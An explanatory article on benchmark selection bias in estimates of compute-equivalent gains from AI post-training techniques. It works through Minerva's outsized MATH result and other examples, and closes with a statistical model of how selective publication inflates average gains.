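# Benchmark selection bias in estimates of AI capability gains

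## How are gains from AI techniques measured, and what is a typical task?

Benchmark selection bias is an error in estimates of how much AI systems improve, which arises when the benchmarks with published results are not representative of the tasks that the estimate is about. Lifland, Becker and Campos listed it among the weaknesses of their own figures in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They reasoned that if researchers publish mainly on the benchmarks where a technique does unusually well, the average of the published results may overstate the technique's gains on typical tasks. Their example was Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, which gained far more on a mathematics benchmark called MATH than on other benchmarks.

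The three wrote in the context of risk assessments by SaferAI, which tries to quantify the dangers of advanced models. They wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after its developer released it openly or someone stole it. They compiled figures from other people's papers, whose authors had chosen what to test and what to report, and ran no experiments themselves.

### From a score to a compute-equivalent gain

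A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a system gets credit when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. To test a technique, researchers run the system with and without it, and call the version without it the baseline. If the baseline scores 40% on GSM8K and the technique raises the score to 55%, the gain is 15 percentage points. That gain is hard to compare with a 15-point gain on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all.

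Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit for measuring gains from different techniques. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from its data. Earlier research had found that models trained with more compute do better, fairly predictably, on a wide range of tasks. Researchers can therefore measure a technique's gain by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

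Their subject was post-training enhancements: techniques that someone applies after a model's initial training, at a small fraction of that training's cost. They sorted these into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
- prompting, for example putting a few solved problems in front of the question
- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise many calls to the model into one longer piece of work
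- solution choice, where the model produces many answers and some rule picks one
- better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset

The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Lifland and colleagues set looser limits of 10% of the training cost and a hundredfold increase in the cost of running the model, and called these numbers "very arbitrary".

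The compute-equivalent gain of a technique then follows in four steps.

1. Take a model that used training compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, and record its score p without the technique.
2. Record the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would score p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

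A gain of 5 means that the technique raised that benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would have. It does not mean that the technique is as useful overall, because extra training tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

Step 3 is difficult because usually nobody has trained the model in question. Davidson and colleagues had to infer the result from published scores, using two methods.

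The first method works when a small model with the technique happens to outscore a larger model without it. Suppose a small model trained with 10²² operations scores 55% with the technique, while a larger plain model trained with 8 × 10²² operations scores 52%. A plain model would need more than eight times the small model's compute to reach 55%, so the gain is at least 8. If the next larger plain model used 50 × 10²² operations and scores 60%, the gain is between 8 and 50, and the published scores cannot narrow that range. One of the survey's real cases has this form. A 6-billion-parameter model produced 100 answers to each GSM8K problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 26.

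Lifland and colleagues adopted this method and called its result a soft lower bound. (They describe the larger plain model as scoring higher, which would give an upper bound. This looks like a slip.) The bound assumes that the two models differ only in training compute and the technique. In two of the survey's thirteen estimates, the models came from different families, and in many others the developers had not trained them in the most efficient way. An inefficiently trained large baseline scores lower than it should, which inflates the estimated gain from the technique.

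The second way compares the model with a curve of plain models' scores at different amounts of compute. Suppose plain models score 30%, 40% and 50% at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. A model with 10²² operations plus the technique scores 46%. A plain model would need 10^22.6 operations, or about 4 × 10²², to reach that score, so the gain is 10^0.6, or roughly 4. In general, if f gives a plain model's score for each amount of compute, and a model with compute C plus the technique scores p*, the gain is f⁻¹(p*)/C.

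Davidson and colleagues used this logic for a verifier trained partly on human judgments of every step of a solution. It scored 8 points higher than an ordinary verifier. About 200 times more training compute had raised scores by 20 points, so they estimated that the technique was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training compute. A straight line through two models is weak evidence for this estimate. The line also can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%, and later work has tended to fit an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* took this approach for o1, the first OpenAI model specially trained in long step-by-step reasoning. It estimated a gain of roughly 9 over the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

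With both methods, the same score improvement counts as a larger gain when extra training compute helps less on the benchmark. In the toy example, a six-point improvement equaled a gain of 4 because plain models improved by ten points per tenfold increase in compute. If they had improved by only two points, the same six-point improvement would have equaled a gain of 1,000. A huge gain may therefore reflect a benchmark on which extra training barely helps, as Davidson and colleagues warned.

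The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute, so any single multiplier holds only at a stated scale. That study compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the efficiency gain was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶.

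### Averaging the gains

The same technique can produce very different gains on different benchmarks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain above 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, and above 7 on question answering. On translation its gain was about 1, which means no improvement, even though it could use the translation system.

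What is the average of 20, 7 and 1? Ordinary addition and division give 9.3. But these numbers are multipliers, and ordinary averages of multipliers behave badly. A technique that multiplies effective training compute by 10 on one benchmark and by one tenth on another has achieved nothing on balance, yet the ordinary average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. The remedy is to average the logarithms. On that scale the two results are +1 and −1 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten, and they average to zero. Toolformer's three figures become 1.3, 0.85 and 0, with a mean of about 0.72, which is a gain of 5.2. Logarithms also fit the way scores behave, since over a fair range each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points. (The 20 and the 7 are lower bounds, so even 5.2 is a floor for those three results and not an estimate.)

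Lifland and colleagues did something close to this. They describe their procedure as a "hacky sort of logarithmic average" that leaned towards the lower values, and they asked in a footnote whether it was principled. They also added a discount to guard against benchmarks that favoured a technique. They sorted benchmarks into clusters and treated five as the most important: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many benchmarks. A technique's gain was to be multiplied by one fifth if it helped in only one cluster, and by two fifths if it helped in two. For WebGPT, a model with a web browser, they multiplied a gain of 20 on question answering by two fifths and entered 8.

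That arithmetic is inconsistent with averaging gains on a logarithmic scale. If a technique has a gain of 20 in two clusters and none in the other three, the logarithmic average is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3. Their rule gave more than double that. For a technique with a gain of 2 in only one cluster, it would give 0.4, as if the technique did harm. The authors called the adjustment naive and ad hoc. Still, it was meant to offset selective benchmarks, and for techniques with large gains it reduced the estimates less than consistent averaging would have.

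A gain on one benchmark, an average gain over many tasks, and a growth rate are different quantities. "WebGPT had a gain above 13 on a set of long-form questions" reports one measurement, while "WebGPT has a gain of 8" is a claim about a whole range of tasks, most of which nobody tested. It is easy to turn the first kind of statement into the second when summarizing results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short digest of the survey by Davidson and colleagues, puts typical gains at 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks", and omitting that qualifier changes the claim.

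To answer SaferAI's question, Lifland and colleagues needed to know how gains grew over time, so they estimated the combined gain of all the techniques available at each date. Techniques overlap, and two ways of searching the web are not worth twice as much as one. They therefore gave each new technique an exponent between 0 and 1, which was a guess at how much it added to earlier techniques of its kind. To combine the five kinds, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on, then multiplied the results. With two kinds worth 100 and 10, the combined gain would be 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400, whereas simple multiplication gives 1,000. A line through the combined gains rose by about one order of magnitude per year, a number they asked readers not to take too seriously.

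### Which tasks count, and for how much

Every step after the first measurement depends on what "typical task" means. Lifland and colleagues used the term "average task", which they defined as the hypothetical mean task that matters for forecasting risk, and they conceded that this was not well defined. Suppose someone's work is nine tenths translation and one tenth looking up facts. Taking Toolformer's gains as 1 for translation and 20 for looking up facts, the weighted average on the logarithmic scale is 20^0.1, or about 1.3. For someone with the opposite mix, it is 20^0.9, or about 15. Neither figure is biased, since both use the same measurements and differ only in the weights. Until someone states the weights, there is no correct average that a published one could overstate.

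According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark score supports a conclusion about new cases only if we assume that the test items come from the same distribution as those cases. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) turns this into a practical requirement that benchmark builders first specify a population of users, a product, a rule for which sessions count and a measurement period. They should also date the result, because the way people use these systems changes over time.

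For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They point out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. An average of published gains therefore depends on which items benchmark makers choose and then on which benchmarks the developers of techniques choose. Lifland and colleagues were worried about the choice of benchmarks.

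One natural choice is to weight tasks by their economic use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, takes this approach. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals in those 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks from their own jobs. The benchmark leaves out manual labour, work that depends on talking to other people, and tasks that need a company's proprietary software. Because each occupation has 30 tasks, a plain average over the full set gives small and large professions equal weight.

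Even "economic" weights involve choices. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights each sector by its share of GDP and then divides that share among occupations in proportion to employment. Dividing it in proportion to total wages instead would give better-paid occupations more weight. Which is right depends on whether one cares about jobs or money, not on any fact about AI systems.

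A simple average over existing benchmarks also assigns weights to tasks, and these weights don't reflect the mix of real work, so the average can be biased even if no one has hidden a bad result. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act over many steps in a browser or on a computer, to occupations in a US government database. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although by their estimate 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute this mostly to convenience, since benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check. In a study of reasoning models, Epoch AI identified the same preference as a source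 of selection bias, because these models do best on easily checked tasks.

A risk assessment would weight tasks very differently. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected a language model to laboratory hardware and synthesised several chemicals. Such work would barely affect an average over the economy, but someone worried about chemical weapons might give it most of the weight and translation none. That person may not want an average at all. Davidson and colleagues advise testing a model for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what is possible. On that view, a large gain on one dangerous task matters even if the technique does little elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues used five equally weighted clusters as stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but it is unclear how well common-sense reasoning represents anything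 dangerous.

### Errors that resemble selection bias

A benchmark result can mislead for other reasons too, and discussions of inflated scores often run them together.

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave this as a reason for abandoning the coding benchmark. Models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, and rising scores increasingly reflected that exposure. Contamination inflates scores, but its effect on a gain is less obvious because a gain compares two scores. If the plain model and the enhanced one have memorised the same answers, both scores rise and the gap may shrink. The measured gain is least reliable when the leaked items are in the data that the technique adds.

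A method can become tuned to a benchmark even when no test data has leaked. Researchers try many variants on the same benchmark and keep the ones that score well, so the method gradually comes to fit that benchmark's quirks. Bean and colleagues liken this to reusing a validation set, the data that developers hold back for choosing between versions of a model. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a related case, InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When human judges compared its answers with those of plain models, its gain exceeded 3,900. But OpenAI had optimised the model for such judgments, and Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic. On many standard language benchmarks, the gain was small or absent.

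Some benchmarks also fail to measure what their makers claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability in question. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A prompt that only taught the format would raise the score, and this would count as a compute-equivalent gain in reasoning even though the model's reasoning had not improved.

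Selection bias can remain even when every score is honest and every benchmark is valid, because the average will still be too high if it leaves out tasks where the technique does little. New test items of the same kind can expose contamination and tuning, and systems have scored markedly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K. Such items would not reveal selection bias, since the technique really does help on them. Detecting it requires results on benchmarks that nobody picked with the technique in mind, so Davidson and colleagues asked for controlled experiments on benchmarks that the researchers specify in advance.

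## Why is one large gain on a mathematics benchmark misleading?

Lifland and colleagues gave Minerva as an example of an unrepresentative result. This is easy to check because Minerva's developers tested it on four benchmarks and reported its scores beside those of the model it was built from. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model at the time, on technical text. They did this with three sizes of PaLM, which had 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

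The new text contained 38.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, with 17.5 billion from web pages containing formulas and 21 billion from scientific papers. Ordinary text from PaLM's original training made up 5% of the mix. Lewkowycz and colleagues put much of their work into cleaning the text while keeping the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, which standard cleaning software often deletes.

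Davidson and colleagues estimate that this further training used about 10% as much compute as the original training, based on the largest model's computing time. The smallest model got proportionally more, with further training on 164 billion tokens, about a fifth of the 780 billion used in PaLM's original training. That is a lot for a post-training enhancement, and this model showed the most striking gains.

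Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested Minerva with majority voting. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ, and a program submits the most common final answer. If fifty solutions end in 5 and twenty end in 4, it submits 5. This helps because there are usually far more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers scatter. On the hardest problems, the smaller models wrote 256 solutions per problem, which takes roughly 256 times as much computation as writing one and exceeds the hundredfold limit that Lifland and colleagues had set.

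### Four benchmarks, four gains

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions, in five levels of difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of a multiple-choice exam. Lewkowycz and colleagues assembled the fourth benchmark, OCWCourses, themselves. It contains 272 undergraduate problems from MIT course materials, on subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity.

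The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models and their compute-equivalent gains. Davidson and colleagues derived these gains by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of training compute. The middle column is roughly the slope of that line, calculated from the scores of the smallest and largest PaLM models.

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B | Points PaLM adds per tenfold compute | Gain from further training | Gain with majority voting |
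|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 7.7% | 3 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 16.2% | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 35.6% | 20 | 5 | 12 |

The four figures for the gain from further training have an arithmetic mean of about 444, which is not close to any of them. Their geometric mean, the average on a logarithmic scale, is about 41, but it drops to about 12 without MATH. MATH contributes 3.2 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude in the total, about as much as the other three benchmarks together. Majority voting widens the spread further, raising the arithmetic mean to about 300,000 and the geometric mean to about 675, or 56 without MATH.

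On GSM8K, Minerva 8B scored 16.2%, well below PaLM 62B at 33.0% and PaLM 540B at 56.5%. A reader who saw only the MATH result would conclude that well-cleaned technical text is worth 1,700 times more training compute. Since PaLM 540B took only about 67 times as much compute as PaLM 8B, that reader would expect Minerva 8B to beat PaLM 540B easily at any kind of mathematics.

The same wrong conclusion is easy to draw from the survey's summary table, which lists a gain above 67 "in math benchmarks" and about 5 "in STEM benchmarks". The mathematics group consists of MATH and OCWCourses, which includes chemistry and relativity. GSM8K contains only mathematics but is in the STEM group. In their main text, Davidson and colleagues call the first group the hardest benchmarks and the second the easier ones, which describes the difference better.

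### The flat baseline

Further training raised the small model's score by similar amounts on three benchmarks, with gains of 12.6 points on MATH, 12.1 on GSM8K and 13.6 on MMLU-STEM. The gains differ greatly when measured by the extra compute needed to match them, because extra compute had helped PaLM far less on MATH than on the other two. From the smallest PaLM to the largest, the MATH score rose only from 1.5% to 8.8%, while the GSM8K score rose from 4.1% to 56.5%.

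The arithmetic is short. If plain models add b points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a technique adds d points, the gain is 10^(d/b). On MMLU-STEM that is 10^(13.6/20), or about 5. On MATH it is 10^(12.6/4), or about 1,400, close to the published 1,700. (On GSM8K the formula gives about 2.5 for the small model. The published 5 fits the 62-billion-parameter model better. Using 2.5 would lower the geometric means from 41 to about 35 and from 12 to about 9.)

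A small b makes the estimated gain very large because b is in the denominator of an exponent. One extra point on MATH multiplies the gain by 1.8, compared with 1.08 on GSM8K. If the baseline were flat, no amount of compute would match the technique and the gain would be infinite. Lifland and colleagues noticed that this could happen on benchmarks where larger models do worse.

The estimated gain from majority voting depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Lifland and colleagues separately estimated gains between 1.4 and 2, using five arithmetic and common-sense benchmarks on which larger models did much better than smaller ones. In the Minerva table, adding majority voting multiplies the gain on MMLU-STEM by 2.4 and the gain on MATH by about 700.

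The estimate of 1,700 also depends on a hypothetical model. Compared with the largest real PaLM, it assumes a plain PaLM with about 25 times the compute, and the estimate with majority voting assumes one with about 18,000 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the straight line continues that far, but PaLM's scores already bend away from it. The scores rose by about 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two sizes and by about 4.7 between the next two. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the same three scores at least as naturally. It puts the gain from further training at about 200 instead of 1,700, and the gain with majority voting at about 1,000 instead of 1,200,000.

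The lower bound of 67 does not depend on a curve. Minerva 8B scored 14.1% on MATH and PaLM 540B scored 8.8%, so a plain model needs more than 67 times the 8B model's compute to match Minerva 8B. Even this bound is somewhat high, because PaLM 540B was undertrained for its size. The same bound is much less certain on OCWCourses, where Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B by 0.6 percentage points, or about two problems out of 272.

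Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of the fitted figures "seem implausibly high" and suspected that the straight line did not capture how scores grow. They also warned that the highest gains in their survey may not transfer to other datasets. Yet their summary table lists the gain from majority voting as above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, marked as a lower bound. No pair of models supports that figure, because the largest plain PaLM had only 67 times the compute of the smallest, and any gain above 67 comes from the fitted line.

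Minerva's MATH score nonetheless reflects a large, real improvement on competition problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched their web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement among its solutions, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. About 8% of the correct answers they sampled had faulty reasoning. At the largest size, further training raised the MATH score from 8.8% to 33.6%, but the GSM8K score only from 56.5% to 58.8%. The mistake is to assume that the same multiplier applies to other tasks. The averages of 41 and 12 call for the same caution, since all four benchmarks are technical and none tests translation, conversation or common sense.

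### Other techniques vary as much

The next table shows the range of gains for four other techniques. The last column gives the single figure that Lifland and colleagues used for their "average task". Their list of techniques does not include Minerva, so its gain on MATH served only as a warning to readers and did not affect their trend.

| Technique | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Figure for an average task |
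|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | about 1 (translation) | above 20 (facts, mathematics, dates) | 7 |
| RETRO | almost none (two datasets) | 43 (Wikitext103) | 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | 1 to 2 (six results) | above 200 (two results) | 26 |
| InstructGPT | none (many language benchmarks) | above 3,900 (following instructions) | 30 |

*Toolformer* (2023) provides a clear example of a flat baseline. It introduced a new set of date questions, such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Answering them requires knowing today's date, which training cannot supply. GPT-J, the model Toolformer is built on, scored 3.9%, and GPT-3, with about 20 times the compute, scored 0.8%. Toolformer could consult a calendar and scored 27.3%. The calendar helped, but the estimated compute gain of "above 20" is uninformative, because GPT-J without any tools also outscored GPT-3 and would get the same figure.

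As a language model predicts the next words of a passage, RETRO looks up similar passages in a large store of text and feeds them to the model. According to *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), this helped most on Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on web pages. It barely helped on Curation Corpus, a set of news summaries. Those summaries contain only information from the article the model has already been given, so other text adds little.

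Some of the Wikipedia result comes from overlap between the test articles and the stored text. In a separate test on Wikitext103, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 23.0 without retrieval, 19.0 with retrieval from Wikipedia, and 3.9 with retrieval from the full store, partly because the full store contained text that overlapped with the test. Retrieval still improved predictions for passages with almost no overlap, but the gain depends heavily on whether the store contains something close to the answer.

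Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, produced a gain of about 2 on a test of physical common sense and more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Results also varied within SuperGLUE. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, given 32 examples, came close to the best systems on some parts but scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on a part that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

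Besides a result of 26 on SuperGLUE, Lifland and colleagues had two results above 200 and six between 1 and 2. If the two are counted as 200 and the six as 1.5, the logarithmic average of all nine is about 6. They entered 26, presumably because SuperGLUE already combines many tests. The true average could be higher than 6, since the largest results are only lower bounds, but the choice shows how the estimate for a whole technique can rest on one prominent benchmark.

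For InstructGPT, the gain above 3,900 comes from multiplying the gains from two steps, fine-tuning on human demonstrations and then further training on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues found no gain on many other benchmarks. Three had smaller gains that were still above 130, one on truthful answers and two on summarising. The technique made the model worse on some public benchmarks, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls an "alignment tax". The same paper notes that public language benchmarks do not reflect how customers used the company's models. By that argument, the small gains are the unrepresentative ones. This objection is fair, so the largest number cannot simply be discarded and the rest assumed to be typical.

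Several of the largest figures also depend on which models existed. RETRO's 43, Minerva's bound of 67 and InstructGPT's 130 each equal the size of the largest model in the comparison divided by the size of the smallest. With a wider range of model sizes, the same technique could have had a higher bound.

### A second layer of selection

The developers of a technique choose which benchmark results to publish, and whoever compiles those results then has to choose among them. Davidson and colleagues explain in an appendix that they generally took one paper for each technique and looked for benchmarks with scores both with and without it. When several pairs of models gave a lower bound on the same benchmark, their rule was to keep the highest.

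On C4, a collection of web pages, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters beat a plain model with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat a plain model with 7.5 billion. The gains are therefore at least 8 and at least 17. If RETRO has one true gain on C4, there is a good argument for the rule of taking the highest bound, because the second bound is more informative than the first. But gains often change with model size, as Davidson and colleagues stress, and the rule then picks the size at which the technique looked best. Chance errors in the scores also tend to inflate the estimate, because the highest of several noisy bounds is likely to be one that was raised by chance.

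The rule had exceptions. If a paper reported several plain baselines, they used the strongest, which lowers the gain. If it reported fine-tuning datasets of several sizes, they used the largest because they cared more about the most capable models, and this usually raises the gain. They also reported only the tasks they believed were "most representative of the actual gains". They left some out because another language model did the grading, and others because they focused on fairness or safety instead of capability. These reasons are sensible, but a reader of the survey can't tell how the missing results would have changed the averages.

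Davidson and colleagues sometimes used their judgment to reduce a figure. Toolformer's translation test consists of questions in six languages about English passages, and Toolformer outscored the much larger GPT-3 in five of the languages. Applying the rule mechanically would have given a gain above 20, but GPT-3 had failed mostly because it did not answer in English as instructed, so they reasonably recorded no significant improvement. Toolformer's translation tool did help in every language, but its fine-tuning had made the model worse in some of them. GPT-3 was an equally poor comparison on the date questions, but Davidson and colleagues kept the gain above 20 there.

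Small gains are also harder to record than large ones. Suppose a technique improves performance as much as doubling compute would, and the next larger model without the technique used nine times as much compute. The enhanced model will normally score lower than the larger one, so comparing them gives no lower bound on the gain. A fitted curve can provide an estimate only if the paper reports enough models without the technique, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that researchers include such comparisons more often when they make the technique look good. In the summary table, RETRO's gain is above 43 on one dataset and "lower for others", and few-shot prompting has a similar entry. An average of the numbers in that table will include the 43 but omit the lower gains, which have no figures.

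### MATH since 2022

The conditions that produced the 1,700 no longer exist. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows 39 models from 2019 to 2025, lists MATH among the benchmarks where the best scores passed 90%. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of the MATH problems, Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026 with 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and it cautions that because the problems have been public for years, they may be in the models' training data.

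Agarwal and Jain (2026) found in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that the developers of the leading models had stopped reporting MATH-500 scores by August 2026. The highest score in their comparison was 98.6%, from a model by the Indian company Sarvam AI. Newer competition problems also leave little room for improvement. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reproduces results from September 2026 in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on that year's AIME, an American contest whose past rounds supplied some of MATH's problems.

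In 2022, plain models' scores on MATH barely rose with compute because the models could solve almost none of the problems. Scores also barely rise with compute once the models can solve almost all of them. If a tenfold increase in compute then adds only 0.2 points, a technique that adds half a point has a compute-equivalent gain of about 300.

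## How does selective publication inflate an average gain?

We can tell that Minerva's gain on MATH is unusually large only because its developers also published smaller ones. If developers publish only their largest gains, an average over many techniques will be too high. How much too high depends mostly on how widely gains vary between benchmarks and how developers choose which ones to report. We can estimate the size of this effect with a small statistical model.

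### A model of measured gains

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the gain that developers measure on one benchmark. It has three parts:

x = μ + b + e

- μ is the technique's average log gain over the whole set of typical tasks.
- b is the real difference for this benchmark, meaning how much more or less the technique helps here than on average. For Toolformer, b is high on date questions and low on translation.
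- e is measurement noise, which covers whatever would change if somebody ran the same comparison again, such as luck in a training run or in the answers that the model happens to produce.

Both b and e average zero over all the benchmarks that developers could have used. We assume that they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ. Then x is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s = √(τ² + σ²), which we call the spread.

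The example used throughout is a technique with a typical gain of 3, so μ = log₁₀ 3 = 0.477, and a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The measured gain lies between 0.95 and 9.5 on about two thirds of benchmarks. It is below 1 on about one in six, so the technique appears to do harm there. This spread is modest compared with the real cases. Toolformer's gains of 20, 7 and 1 have a spread of about 0.66, and Minerva's four gains have a spread of about 1.2, though these are rough estimates because they rest on only three or four results.

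If developers published every result, the average log gain would approach 0.477 as results accumulated, and readers would correctly conclude that the typical gain is 3.

### Publishing the best of several benchmarks

Suppose developers test the technique on n benchmarks and publish only the highest result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The chance that all n results fall below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest result, nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹. Its average, mₙ, is how many spreads above the mean the highest result lies on average. For two benchmarks, m₂ is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger n, numerical integration gives 1.163 for five benchmarks and 1.539 for ten.

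The average published log gain is therefore μ + s·mₙ. With five benchmarks it is 0.477 + 0.5 × 1.163 = 1.059, which is a gain of 10^1.059, or about 11. With ten it is 0.477 + 0.5 × 1.539 = 1.247, a gain of about 18. The next table gives the results for other spreads, with the true typical gain still 3.

| Benchmarks tested | mₙ | Published gain, spread 0.25 | Published gain, spread 0.5 | Published gain, spread 1 |
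|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.9 | 11 | 44 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 18 | 104 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.8 | 26 | 221 |

The spread s affects the size of the inflation more than the number of benchmarks n does. Once n is past about five, doubling it raises mₙ only a little, whereas doubling s squares the factor by which the published gain is too high. The error s·mₙ does not depend on μ, so selection inflates the gains of strong and weak techniques by the same factor, which is 3.8 for the best of five in the running example.

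Developers rarely publish just one result. If they publish the best two of five, the average gain is 7.8, and if they publish the best three, it is 5.7.

Collecting more papers does not remove this inflation. If twenty techniques each have a true typical gain of 3, and the developers of each publish the best of five results, the average of the twenty published gains will lie between about 8 and 16 95% of the time. The usual error bars would look reassuringly narrow but would exclude the true value.

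### Publishing only above a threshold

Developers may instead publish any result that exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is a gain of 5, its logarithm is c = 0.699, which is α = (0.699 − 0.477)/0.5 = 0.444 spreads above the mean. Developers then publish a fraction 1 − Φ(0.444), or about 33%, of their results.

The published results follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the threshold cut off. Its mean is easy to find because the slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z). The area under zφ(z) from α upwards is therefore φ(α), and dividing by the fraction that survives gives the average:

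average published log gain = μ + s·φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

In the example this is 0.477 + 0.5 × 0.3615/0.3286 = 1.027, a gain of about 11. The best of five gives nearly the same figure, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Even if developers withhold only the results in which the technique seemed to do harm (gains below 1), the published average is still inflated, at 4.3.

Unlike choosing the best of five, a threshold also makes techniques look more alike. With a threshold of 5 and a spread of 0.5, techniques with true typical gains of 1, 3 and 10 have published averages of about 8, 11 and 17. The first technique is useless on average, yet its published results look nearly as good as the second's. The techniques differ more clearly in how often they pass the threshold, which is 8%, 33% and 73% of the time, respectively, but readers can't use that information unless developers reveal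 how many tests they ran.

In practice, some results below a cut-off still get published. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, describe this with a function p that gives each possible result's probability of publication. Their standard illustration is a journal that publishes every statistically significant result and one in ten of the others. If developers in the example likewise published every gain above 5 and a tenth of the rest, the average published gain would be 7.7.

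For any rule of this kind, the average published log gain is

μ + Cov(x, p(x)) / E[p(x)]

where the covariance measures how strongly publication goes together with high results, and E[p(x)] is the share of results that developers publish. The formula shows when the bias vanishes. One case is that x does not vary, because the technique helps equally on every benchmark and developers measure it without noise. The other is that the chance of publication has nothing to do with the result. A venue that prints a random tenth of all results loses a lot of information but causes no bias. On the other hand, a reason for choosing a benchmark can sound neutral and still be related to the gain, as with the preference for easily checked tasks.

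### Noise and real differences

The calculations so far used only the total spread, without separating noise from real differences, but that distinction matters a great deal once somebody reruns the benchmark.

If real differences between benchmarks have a spread of τ = 0.4 and noise has a spread of σ = 0.3, the total spread is s = 0.5, because the squares, 0.16 and 0.09, add up to 0.25. The best of five results lies 0.581 above the mean of 0.477 on the log scale. On average, τ²/s² = 0.16/0.25 = 64% of that excess is a real advantage of the chosen benchmark, and the remaining 36% is luck. The noise in a fresh run on the same benchmark averages zero, so the expected log gain is 0.477 + 0.64 × 0.581 = 0.849, or a gain of about 7.

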